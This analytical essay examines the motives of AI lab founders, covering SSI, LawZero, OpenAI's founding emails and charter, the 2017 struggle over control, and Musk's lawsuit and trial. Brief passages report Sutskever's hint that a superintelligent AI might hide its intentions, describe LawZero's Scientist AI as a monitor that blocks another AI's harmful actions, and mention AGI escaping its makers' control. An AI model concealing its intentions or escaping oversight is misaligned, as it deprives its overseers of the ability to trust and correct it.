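Ilya Sutskever, once Hinton's doctoral student, co-founded OpenAI and was its chief scientist until he left in May 2024. A month later he started SSI with the investor Daniel Gross and the researcher Daniel Levy. On its website, the company promised "one goal and one product: a safe superintelligence". Sutskever said that SSI would do nothing else until it had built one, and that this would protect the work from short-term commercial pressure.

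There is little public evidence of Sutskever's motives. He has worried about who would control AGI since at least 2017, when he wrote to his fellow OpenAI founders about it. TechRadar's *Quote of the day by ex-OpenAI chief scientist and SSI co-founder Ilya Sutskever* describes a speech in which he said he expected AI to do everything people can do, and hinted that a superintelligent AI might not be honest about its intentions. A frightened founder or an ambitious one could have said the same. Promising to sell nothing for years looks more costly than making such statements, but investors have paid most of the cost.

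Safe Superintelligence (SSI) raised $1 billion within four months of its founding and later reached a reported valuation of $32 billion, according to Singh's *What are AI neolabs and why are they betting on safe superintelligence?* (October 2026). Nvidia, which makes most of the chips used to train AI, then invested another $5 billion. Citing The Economist, Singh puts SSI's total funding at $8 billion. In August, Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026) had put it at $7 billion. In July, SiliconANGLE's *Ilya Sutskever's Safe Superintelligence gets access to Nvidia's Vera Rubin platform* (2026) reported that SSI was also getting access to Nvidia's newest computing system.

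A for-profit form helps with the promise in one way. Unlike a nonprofit, SSI can sell shares, so it can raise billions without having customers to disappoint if it delays a release.

But SSI's investors expect to get their money back, and the company has promised to earn it from a single product. If its researchers concluded in five years that nobody knows how to make a superintelligence safe, SSI would have to tell its shareholders that it had nothing to sell, lower the safety standard it sets for itself, or sell something else. A nonprofit could publish the same conclusion and say that it had done its job. Because SSI has investors to repay, it would lose a lot by reaching the finding that might matter most, however sincere Sutskever is.

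Some signs suggest that SSI may sell something other than superintelligence. Sutskever said in a November 2025 interview that the plan might change, because the work could take a long time and he saw value in people having contact with powerful AI. Gilad (2026) wrote in a Hebrew article for Globes in August 2026 that SSI was close to launching a product that would ease the memory limits of existing models and adapt to each user as they worked. That sounds more like a better assistant than a superintelligence. Releasing it might be sensible, since developers learn about failures from real use, but it would expose SSI to the pressure from customers and competitors that it had avoided under its original promise.

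### LawZero and Bengio's turn

Bengio is a professor at the University of Montreal who shared the Turing Award, computing's highest prize, with Hinton and LeCun. In June 2025 he launched LawZero in Montreal, with $40 million from philanthropists, to build AI that serves the public interest, according to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check? Build another AI to monitor it, of course*.

Bengio has been frank about why he did not start sooner. In a late 2026 CBS News interview, *"We're racing towards huge dangers," AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio says*, he said his original goal was to understand intelligence. He hoped that a few simple principles might explain it in people, animals and machines, much as the laws of physics explain the physical world. He said he should have seen the most serious risks earlier, and that like most people he had paid too much attention to the good side of his work.

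Bengio made his fullest confession in an open letter to AI researchers, *Bengio: 'If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies'* (Bengio, 2026). He wrote that for a long time he had played down colleagues' arguments that they were building something unsafe. He could not face the thought that his life's work might do harm, so he fell into "motivated reasoning" and believed whatever allowed him to continue the research he loved. He told himself that any catastrophic risks were remote and that other people would find solutions in time. Because of ChatGPT, he could no longer bear the contradiction.

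Bengio's failure was different from Hinton's. In 2015 Hinton could describe the danger and admit that he preferred discovery, but Bengio says his love of the work kept him from seeing the danger clearly. Bengio's case is more worrying for anyone who relies on scientists to give warning, because a researcher who doesn't see the danger clearly will sincerely report that there is little to worry about.

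Like Yudkowsky's memoir, Bengio's confession was useful to its author. He was urging employees of AI companies to resign, and he was more persuasive for admitting that he had once made the same excuses than he would have been if he had only accused them. He was also describing his state of mind from several years before. But the admission does not flatter him as a scientist, and it fits his conduct since ChatGPT. He redirected his research to safety and now asks companies and governments to stop developing ever more capable systems.

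By making LawZero a nonprofit, Yoshua Bengio gave up the shares that a famous AI researcher could easily have had. LawZero can also publish a discouraging result without ruining anybody. But SSI has raised about 200 times as much money. A nonprofit with $40 million can't train models as large as those of the leading companies, so LawZero's ideas will matter only if somebody richer adopts them or a government requires them.

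LawZero's main project is "Scientist AI", a system that would predict and explain without having goals of its own. It could serve as a guardrail by estimating the probability that another AI's proposed action would cause harm, and software would block the action if that probability was too high. The idea resembles the tool AI that Karnofsky proposed in 2012. Part of Yudkowsky's reply applies to Scientist AI too, since someone must still define harm and trust the estimate in situations nobody has seen before.

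LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (July 2026) announced a mathematical framework and a formal safety case, a structured argument that a system will be safe if certain assumptions hold. How much the argument proves depends on whether a real trained system satisfies those assumptions. LawZero's staff hold no shares whose value depends on the answer, although their reputations are at stake.

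### Whether curiosity is safer than profit

A founder seeking profit is rewarded for winning customers and moving quickly, since a company that waits six months may lose its market. A scientist may be happy to spend that long working out why a model behaves oddly. Curious people want to know how things fail, which is a large part of safety research, and they can often find out with a small model that nobody needs to release. Jeff Dean, Google's chief AI scientist, made a related point when he left in August 2026 to found Discovery Loop, a public benefit corporation for scientific discovery. Axios quotes him as telling the New York Times that the company might make decisions against its purely financial interests.

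The advantage shrinks when scientists compete, because most of the credit for a discovery goes to whoever makes it first. Hassabis's hope for a single team failed partly because of what the LessWrong reviewer calls "the egos that AI attracted".

The more serious objection is that curiosity gives nobody a reason to stop. A company will usually withdraw a product that loses money, frightens customers or brings lawsuits. This commercial pressure is weak against the worst outcomes, because nobody could sue after human extinction, but it does work against smaller disasters that might come first. A scientist driven by curiosity, however, would find a dangerous system at least as interesting as a safe one, and would learn the most about superintelligence by building it.

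Musk's company xAI has made curiosity its official purpose by setting out to understand the universe. Musk once telephoned Hinton and suggested that intelligent machines would keep people around out of curiosity. Toronto Life's *Rage Against the Machine* quotes Hinton's reply that this was "a pretty thin thread for existence to hang on". Curiosity could be just as weak a reason to trust founders, because being interested in a machine, or in humanity, is different from caring what happens to it.

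Curiosity also became expensive to pursue. In 2010 a few researchers could do important work on deep learning with modest equipment, but studying the most capable models now takes computing power worth billions. The people who can pay for it usually want a return, so even a scientist who is indifferent to money can end up working to their commercial timetable. DeepMind's founders sold to Google, and SSI took money from Nvidia. Even Discovery Loop, which Dean founded to be freer of financial pressure, will have Google as an investor and supplier of computing.

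So curiosity is probably the safer motive while experiments are cheap and their subject is harmless, but advanced AI meets neither condition. The reason to stop has to come from something other than curiosity, and for Hinton and Bengio it came from fear, once the danger no longer seemed remote. But fear did not stop Legg, who was afraid before he founded DeepMind and built AI anyway, because he thought that nobody could make it safe without understanding how it would work.

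## OpenAI's founding: fear of Google and a promise to benefit everyone

On 25 May 2015 Sam Altman, who ran the start-up funder and adviser Y Combinator, emailed Elon Musk, who ran the carmaker Tesla and SpaceX, about whether anyone could stop humanity from developing AI. Altman thought the answer was "almost definitely not". If AI was coming anyway, he wrote, "it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first". He suggested a "Manhattan Project for AI" that would recruit many of the fifty or so best researchers. A nonprofit would hold the technology for the world, and the researchers would earn what people earn at a successful start-up. Musk replied two hours later that it was "probably worth a conversation".

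On 24 June Altman sent details. He wanted the project to build general AI before anyone else did and to use it for "individual empowerment", because it seemed safest to him for many people to have the technology. Five people would govern the project: Altman, Musk, Bill Gates, the eBay founder Pierre Omidyar and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. A foundation would own the technology and use it "for the good of the world". Where it wasn't obvious what that meant, Altman wrote in a passage quoted in Mother Jones' *The Oligarchy Is Afraid of Itself Too* (2026), "the 5 of us would decide". He hoped to reduce the researchers' conflict of interest by giving them salaries and shares in YC, so that their wealth would not depend on what they built. He also wanted to delay a letter he had planned about AI regulation until the project was under way. Musk answered, "Agree on all".

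Musk and Altman went on to found OpenAI, and these emails became public because Musk later sued it and OpenAI published some of them in its defence. They were written without hindsight, but Altman was asking for Musk's help, and Musk already feared Google, so the mention of Google may reflect Musk's fears as much as Altman's. Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter* quotes the May email to show that OpenAI began as an attempt to solve the problem of profit-driven development of AGI. The nonprofit form supports this reading, although Altman named Google, not profit, as the problem.

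The evidence about Musk is stronger. In February 2016, when he had already promised to fund the project and had nobody to impress, he told Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief technology officer, that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress". He thought it would be very bad news if DeepMind won.

### The argument for building it first

Altman's May email contains most of an argument that other founders have used since. With the gaps filled in, it runs:

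1. Somebody will build AGI whatever we do.
2. If we stay out, Google will probably be first.
3. The world would be better off if we built it than if Google did.
4. By joining in, we make it more likely that the better builder comes first, and we don't make the outcome worse in some other way.
5. So we should try to build it first.

The second premise was reasonable in 2015, but the others are more doubtful. Google owned DeepMind, and Musk later testified that Google had all the money, computers and talent for AI (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026).

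Altman may have been right that nobody could stop AI for ever, but his argument also depends on nobody being able to delay it much or change the conditions under which people build it. A delay of ten years, for example, might give researchers time to make it safe. Altman did not really believe that outsiders were so powerless. In the same email he promised to support regulation, which would be pointless if governments could change nothing. He also thought that about fifty researchers mattered most, and if talent was that scarce, their choices could affect how soon AGI arrived.

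Altman did not explain why he and Musk would be better than Google. DeepMind's founders had worried about advanced AI for years and had made Google accept an ethics board and a ban on military use. *Ego, fear and money* (Metz, Weise and colleagues, 2023) says that they too believed they were uniquely placed to protect the world because they understood the risks, and calls it a paradox that the people most worried about AI are among the most determined to create it. Almost any founder can sincerely believe that he would do better than his rivals. Anthropic's founders later believed this of themselves, and OpenAI was among the rivals they hoped to improve on. Several groups can't all be the most careful, so a founder's confidence that his group is the most careful is weak evidence that it is.

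A better version of the argument doesn't require OpenAI's founders to be especially good people. In March 2016, Brockman drafted an answer for a magazine's fact checker saying that many agents with about the same capabilities could keep any one bad actor in check. A second laboratory would then be useful simply because Google would no longer be alone. This is a good answer to the fear that one company or person will use AGI to rule everybody else, but a bad answer to the fear that AGI will escape its makers' control, because every additional builder is another chance for a fatal mistake. The founders had both fears, and a new laboratory that reduced one danger could increase the other.

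In January 2016, a correspondent whose name is redacted in the court papers warned Musk that giving AI away would not solve the safety problem and might make it worse. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's research director, replied to his colleagues that they should become less open as they got closer to building AGI. That would limit who could copy a dangerous system, but it would also reduce the wide distribution that was supposed to make OpenAI safer than Google.

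The fourth premise, which Altman did not mention, is about how a new competitor affects the others. Some effects were immediate. On the day OpenAI announced itself, Altman told Musk that DeepMind was about to make OpenAI's recruits "massive counteroffers", and OpenAI soon raised its founding researchers' salaries by $100,000. Two months later Musk wanted the staff to have "a high sense of urgency". After OpenAI released ChatGPT in 2022, Google hurried out its own chatbot and merged its two main AI groups to catch up. Google might have moved as fast in response to another competitor, so nobody can say how much of this was due to OpenAI.

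Whether a safer newcomer reduces the risk of catastrophe depends heavily on how its rival responds, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose that Google, left alone, would have a 10 percent chance of causing a catastrophe. A more careful newcomer would have a 6 percent chance, but competition would make Google hurry and raise its chance to 12 percent. If the newcomer's chance of winning is p, the total risk is 6p + 12(1 − p) percent, which is below 10 percent only if p is greater than one third. With a smaller chance of winning, the newcomer would increase the risk by entering, even though it is safer than Google. But if competition made Google more careful and lowered its chance to 9 percent, the newcomer would reduce the risk by entering even if it had no chance of winning.

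OpenAI's founders didn't discuss their chances in this way, at least in the emails that have come out. Musk told the staff in December 2015 that competitors outgunned them "by a ridiculous margin", but that he liked the odds. By December 2018 he put OpenAI's chance of mattering, without a dramatic change, at "0%. Not 1%". Andrej Karpathy, a founding member who had moved to Tesla, had already told him in January 2018 that if OpenAI couldn't seriously compete but kept publishing its research, it might be making things worse by helping Google for free.

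The usual reply is that if a few worried people refuse to build AGI, others will build it anyway, leaving the worried people blameless but without influence. OpenAI made this point in its 2018 charter, when it said that campaigning for policy and safety would be "insufficient" and that it had to be at the cutting edge itself. The reply has some force. Sutskever was working for Google before he joined OpenAI, so if he had refused Musk and Altman, he might have gone on doing similar work for the company they feared.

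But the reply also undermines the case for joining the race, because founders too unimportant to speed it up were probably too unimportant to win it. A defender of the founders has to say that they could change who built advanced AI first without much changing when it was built, or how carefully. This is possible, since a new laboratory that hires its rival's best people may slow the rival down. But it is a claim about a particular market for researchers, and the founders would have needed evidence for it.

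### Musk's quarrel with Larry Page

Musk, who helped found OpenAI, gave a simpler explanation to a jury in April 2026. He said the organisation exists because Larry Page, Google's co-founder, called him a "specieist", meaning someone who favours humans over the digital life-forms of the future. *Elon Musk accuses Google co-founder of loving robots as much as people* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that Musk placed the conversation in 2015. According to Musk's testimony, as reported in *Key takeaways from Musk's testimony at OpenAI trial* (Aaj News), he also asked Page what would happen if AI wiped out all humans, and Page said this would be fine as long as artificial intelligence survived.

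Other people confirm parts of the story. Metz and colleagues, who spoke to two people who had attended Musk's birthday party in the Napa Valley, describe an argument there by a fire pit, with some of the thirty or so guests listening. Page said that humans would eventually merge with machines and that different kinds of intelligence would compete for resources, with the best winning. He then used the insult. Page's opinions also appear in Max Tegmark's book *Life 3.0*, where, according to Slashdot's *AI's 'Cheerful Apocalyptics'*, he argued that digital life was the natural and desirable next step in "cosmic evolution" and that it would be wrong to restrain it. So Page very probably held roughly the views Musk describes, but the claim that he expressed indifference to human extinction in those words rests on Musk's testimony.

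The accounts differ on when and where the quarrel took place. Metz and colleagues date the party to July 2015. In *The control key* (2023), Musk's biographer Walter Isaacson describes a passionate debate at a birthday party in the same valley in 2013. In a 2025 deposition, Musk recalled having the conversation while he was staying at Page's house. The two men often talked about AI late at night, so Musk may now remember several quarrels as one.

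The date matters because Musk had already agreed to Altman's plan by 24 June 2015. If the insult came in July, it can't have been the reason he agreed, although it may have made him more determined. If it came in 2013, he waited two years to act on it, and did so only after Altman wrote to him. Either way, Musk probably exaggerates when he tells a court that OpenAI exists because of one insult. He had other reasons to resent Google. He had put $5 million into DeepMind to keep an eye on its work, according to Isaacson, and lost that access when Google bought the company. Metz and colleagues say he was angry about it.

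Musk and Page stopped speaking at around this time, which ended their argument about the future of humanity. Musk testified that Page refused to talk to him again after he recruited Sutskever from Google.

### What the founders told the public

On 11 December 2015 OpenAI (2015) announced itself as a nonprofit that would advance AI in the way "most likely to benefit humanity as a whole", without needing to make a financial return. The founders wrote that it would be important to have a leading research institution that could put a good outcome for everyone ahead of its own interests. They encouraged researchers to publish their work and promised to share any patents with the world. They discussed the damage AI might do in only half a sentence and did not mention Google or DeepMind.

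Earlier drafts had been closer to the private letters, and with each revision the text became less like a warning about a rival and more like a hope for everybody. Musk had suggested calling the organisation "Freemind", in contrast to what he called DeepMind's "one-ring-to-rule-them-all approach". On 8 December he sent Altman an opening section in which the purpose was to ensure that "the power of digital intelligence is not overly concentrated". Altman changed this to a wish that AI should "not be concentrated in the hands of the few". In the published version, the founders said that AI should be "as broadly and evenly distributed as is possible safely".

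The founders had a practical reason for the change. Brockman told Musk in November that he wanted them to enter the field as "a neutral group" and shift the conversation towards humanity winning instead of any one company, which he thought was the best way to become a leading research institution. Musk reminded Altman that the whole point of the announcement was to attract talented people, many of whom worked for the companies the founders feared. He also insisted that they announce $1 billion in funding instead of $100 million, "to avoid sounding hopeless" beside Google and Facebook. He said he would cover whatever the others didn't provide, and eventually gave about $38 million.

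The announcement could still have been sincere. Someone who fears that one company will control AGI has a good reason to want AGI's benefits shared, and Brockman used much the same language in private. He told a possible recruit that the aim was to avoid turning anyone into a "quadrillion-dollar company or omnipotent surveillance state". But readers of the announcement would have thought that OpenAI was founded out of hope, and would not have guessed how much its founders worried about being beaten.

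The word "open" was more misleading. In his reply of January 2016, Sutskever wrote that it meant everyone should benefit from AI after OpenAI had built it, and that it was "totally OK to not share the science". He thought sharing everything was the right strategy for the time being, partly because it helped with recruitment. Musk answered, "Yup". The founders may have had good safety reasons to plan for secrecy, but people who joined because OpenAI promised openness did not know that the founders expected to abandon that promise.

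The wording of OpenAI's public statements has also changed since. Conn's *OpenAI Announced* (2015) reprinted the announcement the day it came out, including the phrase "as is possible safely", and MIT Technology Review's *A Billion-Dollar Effort to Make a Kinder AI* (2015) quoted the same words the next day. The copy on OpenAI's website now reads "as possible", without "safely", though someone may simply have tidied an awkward phrase. Willison's *The evolution of OpenAI's mission statement* (2026) compared the statements of purpose that OpenAI files each year and found that the 2024 version no longer mentioned safety, as earlier versions had.

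### The struggle for control in 2017

By the summer of 2017 OpenAI's leaders had decided that they needed far more computing power than a nonprofit could probably afford. Sutskever estimated in July that AGI would take up to $10 billion of hardware. On 11 August OpenAI's program beat the world's best players at a one-against-one version of the video game Dota. Musk wrote that night that it was time for the next step and called the victory "the triggering event". The four leaders, Musk, Altman, Brockman and Sutskever, agreed that OpenAI should have a for-profit company, then argued for six weeks about who would control it.

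OpenAI (2024) published many of the messages in an article to show that Musk had wanted a for-profit OpenAI himself. The selection is partisan, but Musk's own emails support the main point. He wanted to be chief executive and to own more than half the shares. He wrote that he would "unequivocally have initial control", though this would "change quickly" as the board grew to twelve members, or perhaps sixteen if it really ended up deciding "the fate of the world". With sixteen members, he would have a quarter of the influence, the least he would be comfortable with. On 15 September his wealth manager registered a public benefit corporation for the purpose. OpenAI says Musk claimed on a call that he did not care about the shares for himself but needed $80 billion for a city on Mars.

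On 20 September Sutskever sent Musk a letter he had written with Brockman, headed "Honest Thoughts". They wrote that Musk had said he did not want to control the final AGI, but had shown them during the negotiation that "absolute control is extremely important to you". As an example, they said he had insisted on being chief executive so that everyone would know who was in charge, even though he had said he hated the job. They reminded him that OpenAI existed to prevent an "AGI dictatorship", which Musk feared Demis Hassabis might create, and said it would be a bad idea to set up a structure in which Musk could become a dictator.

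They also told Altman that they couldn't fully trust his judgement, because they didn't understand why he too cared so much about being chief executive, and the reasons he gave had changed. They asked him, "Is AGI truly your primary motivation? How does it connect to your political goals?"

Brockman and Sutskever knew Musk and Altman well and had talked to them for weeks, but they still had to infer the two men's motives from their behaviour. Musk insisted on running the company that would build AGI, which was hard to explain if, as he said, he disliked running companies and didn't want to control AGI. They noticed that Altman kept making the same demand but gave changing reasons for it, which suggests that none of those reasons was the real one.

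Neither inference is conclusive. Musk was the main donor, and donors often want control so that nobody wastes their money. His plan would also have reduced his share of the votes over time, and he wrote that if everyone else on the board was truly against him and his allies, "we should probably lose". Altman might have changed his reasons because he was still thinking. Sutskever and Brockman, who wrote the letter, also wanted something from the negotiation. They admitted that they had let the prospect of financial return in two or three years drive their decisions, and so had not challenged Musk about control. This admission is more convincing than their criticisms of the others, because they gained nothing by making it. Brockman was also writing about his hopes and doubts in a private journal, which later became evidence in Musk's lawsuit.

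The most useful part of the letter is Brockman and Sutskever's fear that Musk would choose to keep absolute control when the time came, "despite current intent to the contrary". They did not accuse him of lying. Even if Musk sincerely meant in 2017 to give up power, he might feel differently when the company was close to AGI, and by then nobody could make him keep his word. They therefore wanted a structure that would be safe whatever his motives turned out to be.

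Musk replied within minutes that he had had enough. He said he would stop funding OpenAI until they committed to staying, because otherwise he was a fool providing "free funding for you to create a startup". He too was guessing at motives. Altman wrote that he remained enthusiastic about the nonprofit, but said privately he had lost a lot of trust in Brockman and Sutskever.

OpenAI stayed a nonprofit for the time being. In January 2018 Musk told the others that it was on "a path of certain failure relative to Google" and that he saw only two ways to avoid this, a major expansion of OpenAI or of Tesla's own AI work. The others did not want to join Tesla, and he left the board in February. The fear of Google that had helped to create OpenAI now gave him a respectable reason to leave, but he had also failed to get control of it, and that may have been his real reason.

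### The charter and the capped profit

On the day Musk predicted failure, Brockman sent him a plan and called the moral high ground "our biggest tool" in it. To keep it, he wrote, OpenAI should try its best to remain a nonprofit and put more effort into safety than the "fig leaf" Musk had noticed elsewhere. He also wrote, "It doesn't matter who wins if everyone dies." Brockman seems to have cared about safety, and he also saw that a reputation for caring about it would help OpenAI recruit researchers and influence governments. The same policy served both purposes, so an outsider could not have told the two motives apart.

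OpenAI published its charter that April. The founders' worry about Google had broadened into a worry that the last stage of AGI development would become "a competitive race without time for adequate safety precautions". OpenAI promised to stop competing with and start assisting any "value-aligned" and "safety-conscious" project that came close to building AGI first. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the other project would succeed within two years.

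This pledge was a serious answer to the objection that one more competitor makes a race worse. In a two-way race, a competitor that promises to stop when it falls behind removes much of the reason to hurry. But OpenAI would decide whether the leader deserved its help. In 2018 the most likely leader was DeepMind, and OpenAI's founders had spent three years telling one another that DeepMind's chief executive might become a dictator. They could easily have concluded that the pledge did not apply to DeepMind, the rival for which it was most needed. In April 2026 OpenAI issued new guiding principles without the pledge, according to a report carried by index.vn, although the charter was still on its website in June.

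In March 2019 OpenAI announced a company called OpenAI LP (OpenAI, 2019). Its leaders said they would need to invest billions of dollars in computing and staff, and that no existing legal form let them raise enough money while serving the mission. They had been franker in a draft they sent to Musk five days earlier: "We haven't been able to raise that much money as a nonprofit". They also wrote in the draft that they had considered becoming an ordinary for-profit but feared this would mean giving up the mission. Musk replied by asking them to make clear that he had no financial interest in the new company.

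OpenAI called its new form "capped-profit". Investors and employees could make money up to a limit, and anything above it would go to the nonprofit, whose board controlled the company. The first investors could receive up to 100 times what they put in, so someone who invested $10 million could make $1 billion before the cap applied. Nonprofit Quarterly (2019) called the structure "chimerical" and mocked the assurance that OpenAI's intentions were pure. The cap would be a sacrifice only if the company became one of the most valuable in history. OpenAI's leaders said they expected that if they succeeded, so they may have thought they were giving up a great deal. The cap cost them little in the meantime, and Microsoft invested $1 billion the same year. OpenAI's *Our structure* explains that in October 2025 a public benefit corporation under a renamed foundation replaced the capped-profit company.

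The new structure also removed a safeguard Altman had proposed in his letter of June 2015, that the researchers' wealth should not depend on what they built. After 2019 employees could hold a stake in OpenAI itself. To limit the conflict of interest, its leaders allowed only a minority of board members to hold such stakes, and barred those members from votes in which the investors' interests might conflict with the mission. These restrictions did not apply to the researchers who had to judge whether a system was safe to release.

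## Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI: what a court learned about motive

Elon Musk sued OpenAI, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman in a state court in February 2024, withdrew the case in June and sued again in a federal court in August. He said they had taken his money for a charity and then turned the charity into a business to enrich themselves. OpenAI replied that he wanted to slow down a competitor of xAI, which he had founded in 2023. Each side accused the other of hiding its real motive, and the lawsuit let their lawyers demand private papers and question people under oath.

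### What Musk had to prove

Musk started with 26 claims, many of which Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers dismissed early. He dropped his fraud claims on the eve of the trial, according to *‘He wanted to be CEO’* (Lichtenberg, 2026). His two main remaining claims against OpenAI were breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment. A charitable trust exists when someone gives property for a charitable purpose and intends to bind the recipient to that purpose. Unjust enrichment means unfairly keeping a benefit received at someone else's expense.

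Musk gave OpenAI about $38 million, according to the judge's January 2026 ruling, reproduced in FindLaw's *Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026). For a time he gave $5 million a quarter. He also paid $12.7 million in office rent, and kept paying it until September 2020, more than two years after he left the board. OpenAI (2025) said in its motion that it received about $133 million in donations from 2016 to 2020, so Musk provided more than a quarter of the total.

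Musk had no written contract. When the judge asked why he had given so much without one, his lawyer answered that Musk's relationship with Altman was "built on trust" (Fortune, 2025). In March 2025 the judge refused to stop OpenAI's restructuring before a trial because whether a charitable trust existed was still "a toss-up", according to Law360's *Musk Fails To Block OpenAI From Turning Into For-Profit Entity*.

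A gift to a charity can create a trust if it is for a specific purpose, such as medical research, but not if it is for the charity's general purposes. OpenAI's lawyers said the donations were general. Musk said he had given on two conditions, that OpenAI remain a nonprofit and that it make its technology open source. OpenAI's founding certificate only partly supported him. It ruled out organising OpenAI for anyone's private gain, but said OpenAI would seek open-source release only "when applicable".

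The private motives of Altman and Brockman play no part in this test. They would have breached a trust that forbade changing OpenAI even if they had made the change purely for humanity's sake, and they would have breached nothing if they had kept every condition while caring only about money. A court can read a certificate and trace a payment much more reliably than it can discover why someone acted. Donors also need a promise that still binds the charity after its managers change their minds or leave.

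Fraud depends more on what people were thinking. Under California law, someone who makes a promise without intending to keep it may have made a false statement of fact, so Musk had to show what Altman and Brockman intended when they reassured him. He did not have to show why they intended it, because deceiving a donor for the good of humanity is still deception. Sam Brunson, a professor of nonprofit law, told Lichtenberg that donors who dislike what a charity later does can normally only stop giving, unless somebody lied to them when they gave. Musk's lawyers therefore spent two years looking for a lie, and thought they had found one in Brockman's journal.

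### Brockman's journal

Brockman kept notes that mixed records of meetings with his own thoughts. Musk's lawyers obtained them through discovery, when each side in a lawsuit must hand over relevant documents. The most important entry is from 6 November 2017. The talks about a for-profit company had collapsed in September, and Musk now wanted the others to commit to the nonprofit.

After breakfast with Ilya Sutskever, Brockman wrote that the "conclusion is we truly want the b-corp", meaning a public benefit corporation. He added that he "cannot say that we are committed to the non-profit", because "if three months later we're doing b-corp then it was a lie". He expected a nasty fight with Musk, and predicted that "his story will correctly be that we weren't honest with him in the end". Later in the entry he wrote that it would be "wrong to steal the non-profit from him", and that converting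 it without him would be "pretty morally bankrupt". Musk's lawyers quoted these lines, which together seem to admit wrongdoing.

The day after the judge's ruling, OpenAI's *The truth Elon left out* (2026) printed much more of the entry. Right after the sentence about a lie, Brockman wrote, "statement must be, right now we have these concerns", and added that they wanted to see how fundraising went. In this context, he seems to be rejecting a promise he might not keep and working out what he could truthfully say instead. According to the notes, Sutskever also said that his preferences were not "set in stone" and that he could be happy with a nonprofit, and Altman said he wanted Musk to stay on the board. Brockman's first choice was a public benefit corporation with a suitable control structure, his second was a nonprofit with plenty of money, and his third was to quit and do something else.

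The remark about stealing the nonprofit follows Brockman's account of a friendly meeting with Musk. Musk had told them that nobody would give a charity the sums they needed, but encouraged them to try and said he would like to learn from them if they succeeded. Brockman thought the meeting had gone as well as it could have.

Musk's reading explains why Brockman expected Musk to "correctly" accuse them of dishonesty. It also explains Brockman's unease and his admission that "the true answer is that we want him out". But Brockman had little reason to draft a truthful statement for himself if he was planning to lie. OpenAI also kept trying to raise money as a nonprofit, and did not announce its for-profit company until sixteen months later.

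OpenAI explains the draft statement and the fundraising better. It says the commitment Musk wanted included two more board seats for him and promises from Brockman and Sutskever not to quit for some time. They thought it would be deceptive to accept and then create a company without his approval, so they never accepted. "No one ever lied to Elon," OpenAI wrote, and no one told him they had accepted terms they hadn't. But Musk's broader complaint was that they had reassured him about the nonprofit in general, and Altman and Brockman had both done so in September. OpenAI also says Musk and his staff already knew Brockman and Sutskever preferred a company. If so, it is hard to see why Brockman thought Musk could correctly call them dishonest.

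According to Brockman's notes, they told Musk they wanted to get more results and raise money within the nonprofit. This was true, but left out how much they would have liked a company without him. Perhaps Brockman avoided lying outright about the future but let Musk believe something more reassuring than the truth. That would explain the careful draft and the guilty prediction.

According to *OpenAI Co-Founder Greg Brockman Defends Company's For-Profit Pivot*, an anonymous repost of a trial report, Brockman said at the trial that by "morally bankrupt" he had meant voting Musk off the board, which might have served the mission but would have made it "hard to look at yourself in the mirror". This is plausible, since the same entry records Sutskever's view that they morally should not kick Musk out. If so, the objection no longer applied once Musk resigned in February 2018. However, Brockman's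 note specifically mentions converting the nonprofit without Musk, and OpenAI later moved most of its work into a for-profit company without him.

OpenAI complained that Musk had cherry-picked the journal, but its own long extract also leaves things out. The extract has a gap just after the prediction about Musk's story. It also omits the line "Financially, what will take me to $1B?", from September 2017, and the remark that "it would be nice to be making the billions", written a few days after the November meeting. Sherwood News' *OpenAI President Greg Brockman wanted a billion dollars* (2026) dates the first of these to August 2018, but the judge's date makes more sense, because Brockman was looking for a way "to get out from Elon" and Musk had already been off the board for six months by August 2018.

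These lines show that Brockman thought about becoming rich, but not how much the thought influenced him. In the same September entry he asked whether Musk was the leader he would choose, and wrote that accepting Musk's terms would destroy both "our ability to choose" and "the economics". He disliked the terms for at least two reasons, and may not have known which mattered more. He had not kept the financial reason entirely secret, since he and Sutskever admitted it in their letter to Musk that month.

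Musk's lawyers also shortened a quotation in his favour. In a court filing, they wrote that Musk had insisted OpenAI remain "essentially [a] philanthropic endeavor". According to the notes of the call, he asked how to "transition from non-profit to something which is essentially philanthropic endeavor" that was also some kind of company. The judge repeated the shorter version in her summary of the facts.

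### The judge's ruling

In January 2026, Gonzalez Rogers refused to decide the case without a trial. When a defendant asks for summary judgment, the judge must interpret the evidence in the other side's favour and ask whether a real dispute remains. She wrote that Brockman's notes "could be read to suggest" that he intended to deceive Musk. This was enough to send the fraud claim to trial, but it was not a finding that he had deceived anyone. The blog ChatGPT Is Eating the World pointed out that the journal was still under seal and that the passages she quoted could be interpreted innocently.

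She also relied on a less famous document, an email from Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott. After Altman told Microsoft in early 2018 about plans for a commercial venture, Scott wondered whether OpenAI's big donors knew. He could not imagine that they had funded an open effort so that it could build "a closed, for profit thing on its back". Scott wrote the email six years before the lawsuit and had no reason to help Musk. It is good evidence that a knowledgeable outsider thought the plans departed from what donors had paid for, although Scott could not have known why Altman wanted a commercial venture.

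### The trial

Jury selection began in Oakland on 27 April 2026. The judge ordered both sides not to discuss AI's dangers to humanity. "This is not a trial on the safety risks of artificial intelligence," she said, according to Fortune (2026). The founders had set up OpenAI largely because of those risks, but the jury heard mostly about money, control and honesty.

Brockman confirmed that he had put no money into OpenAI and owned a stake worth almost $30 billion. Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, showed him a 2015 email in which Brockman asked Marissa Mayer, then head of Yahoo, for a donation and said he would give $100,000. Brockman acknowledged that he had never given the money but denied lying. Since Brockman had once wondered how to reach $1 billion, Molo asked why he had not donated $29 billion to the nonprofit, a question that Bloomberg Law's *Musk's Lawyer Pushes OpenAI's Brockman to Give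 Back $29 Billion* (2026) also reports. Sherwood News describes Brockman wavering before he said that he had asked Altman how to donate.

Brockman's failure to give the $100,000 he had promised may be better evidence about him than the $30 billion that made the headlines. Nobody in 2017 could have known what OpenAI would be worth, and a man can become very rich from work he would have done anyway. But Brockman had used his promise to persuade someone else to give, and although he may have forgotten it or been short of cash at the time, he did not keep it when doing so would have cost him money.

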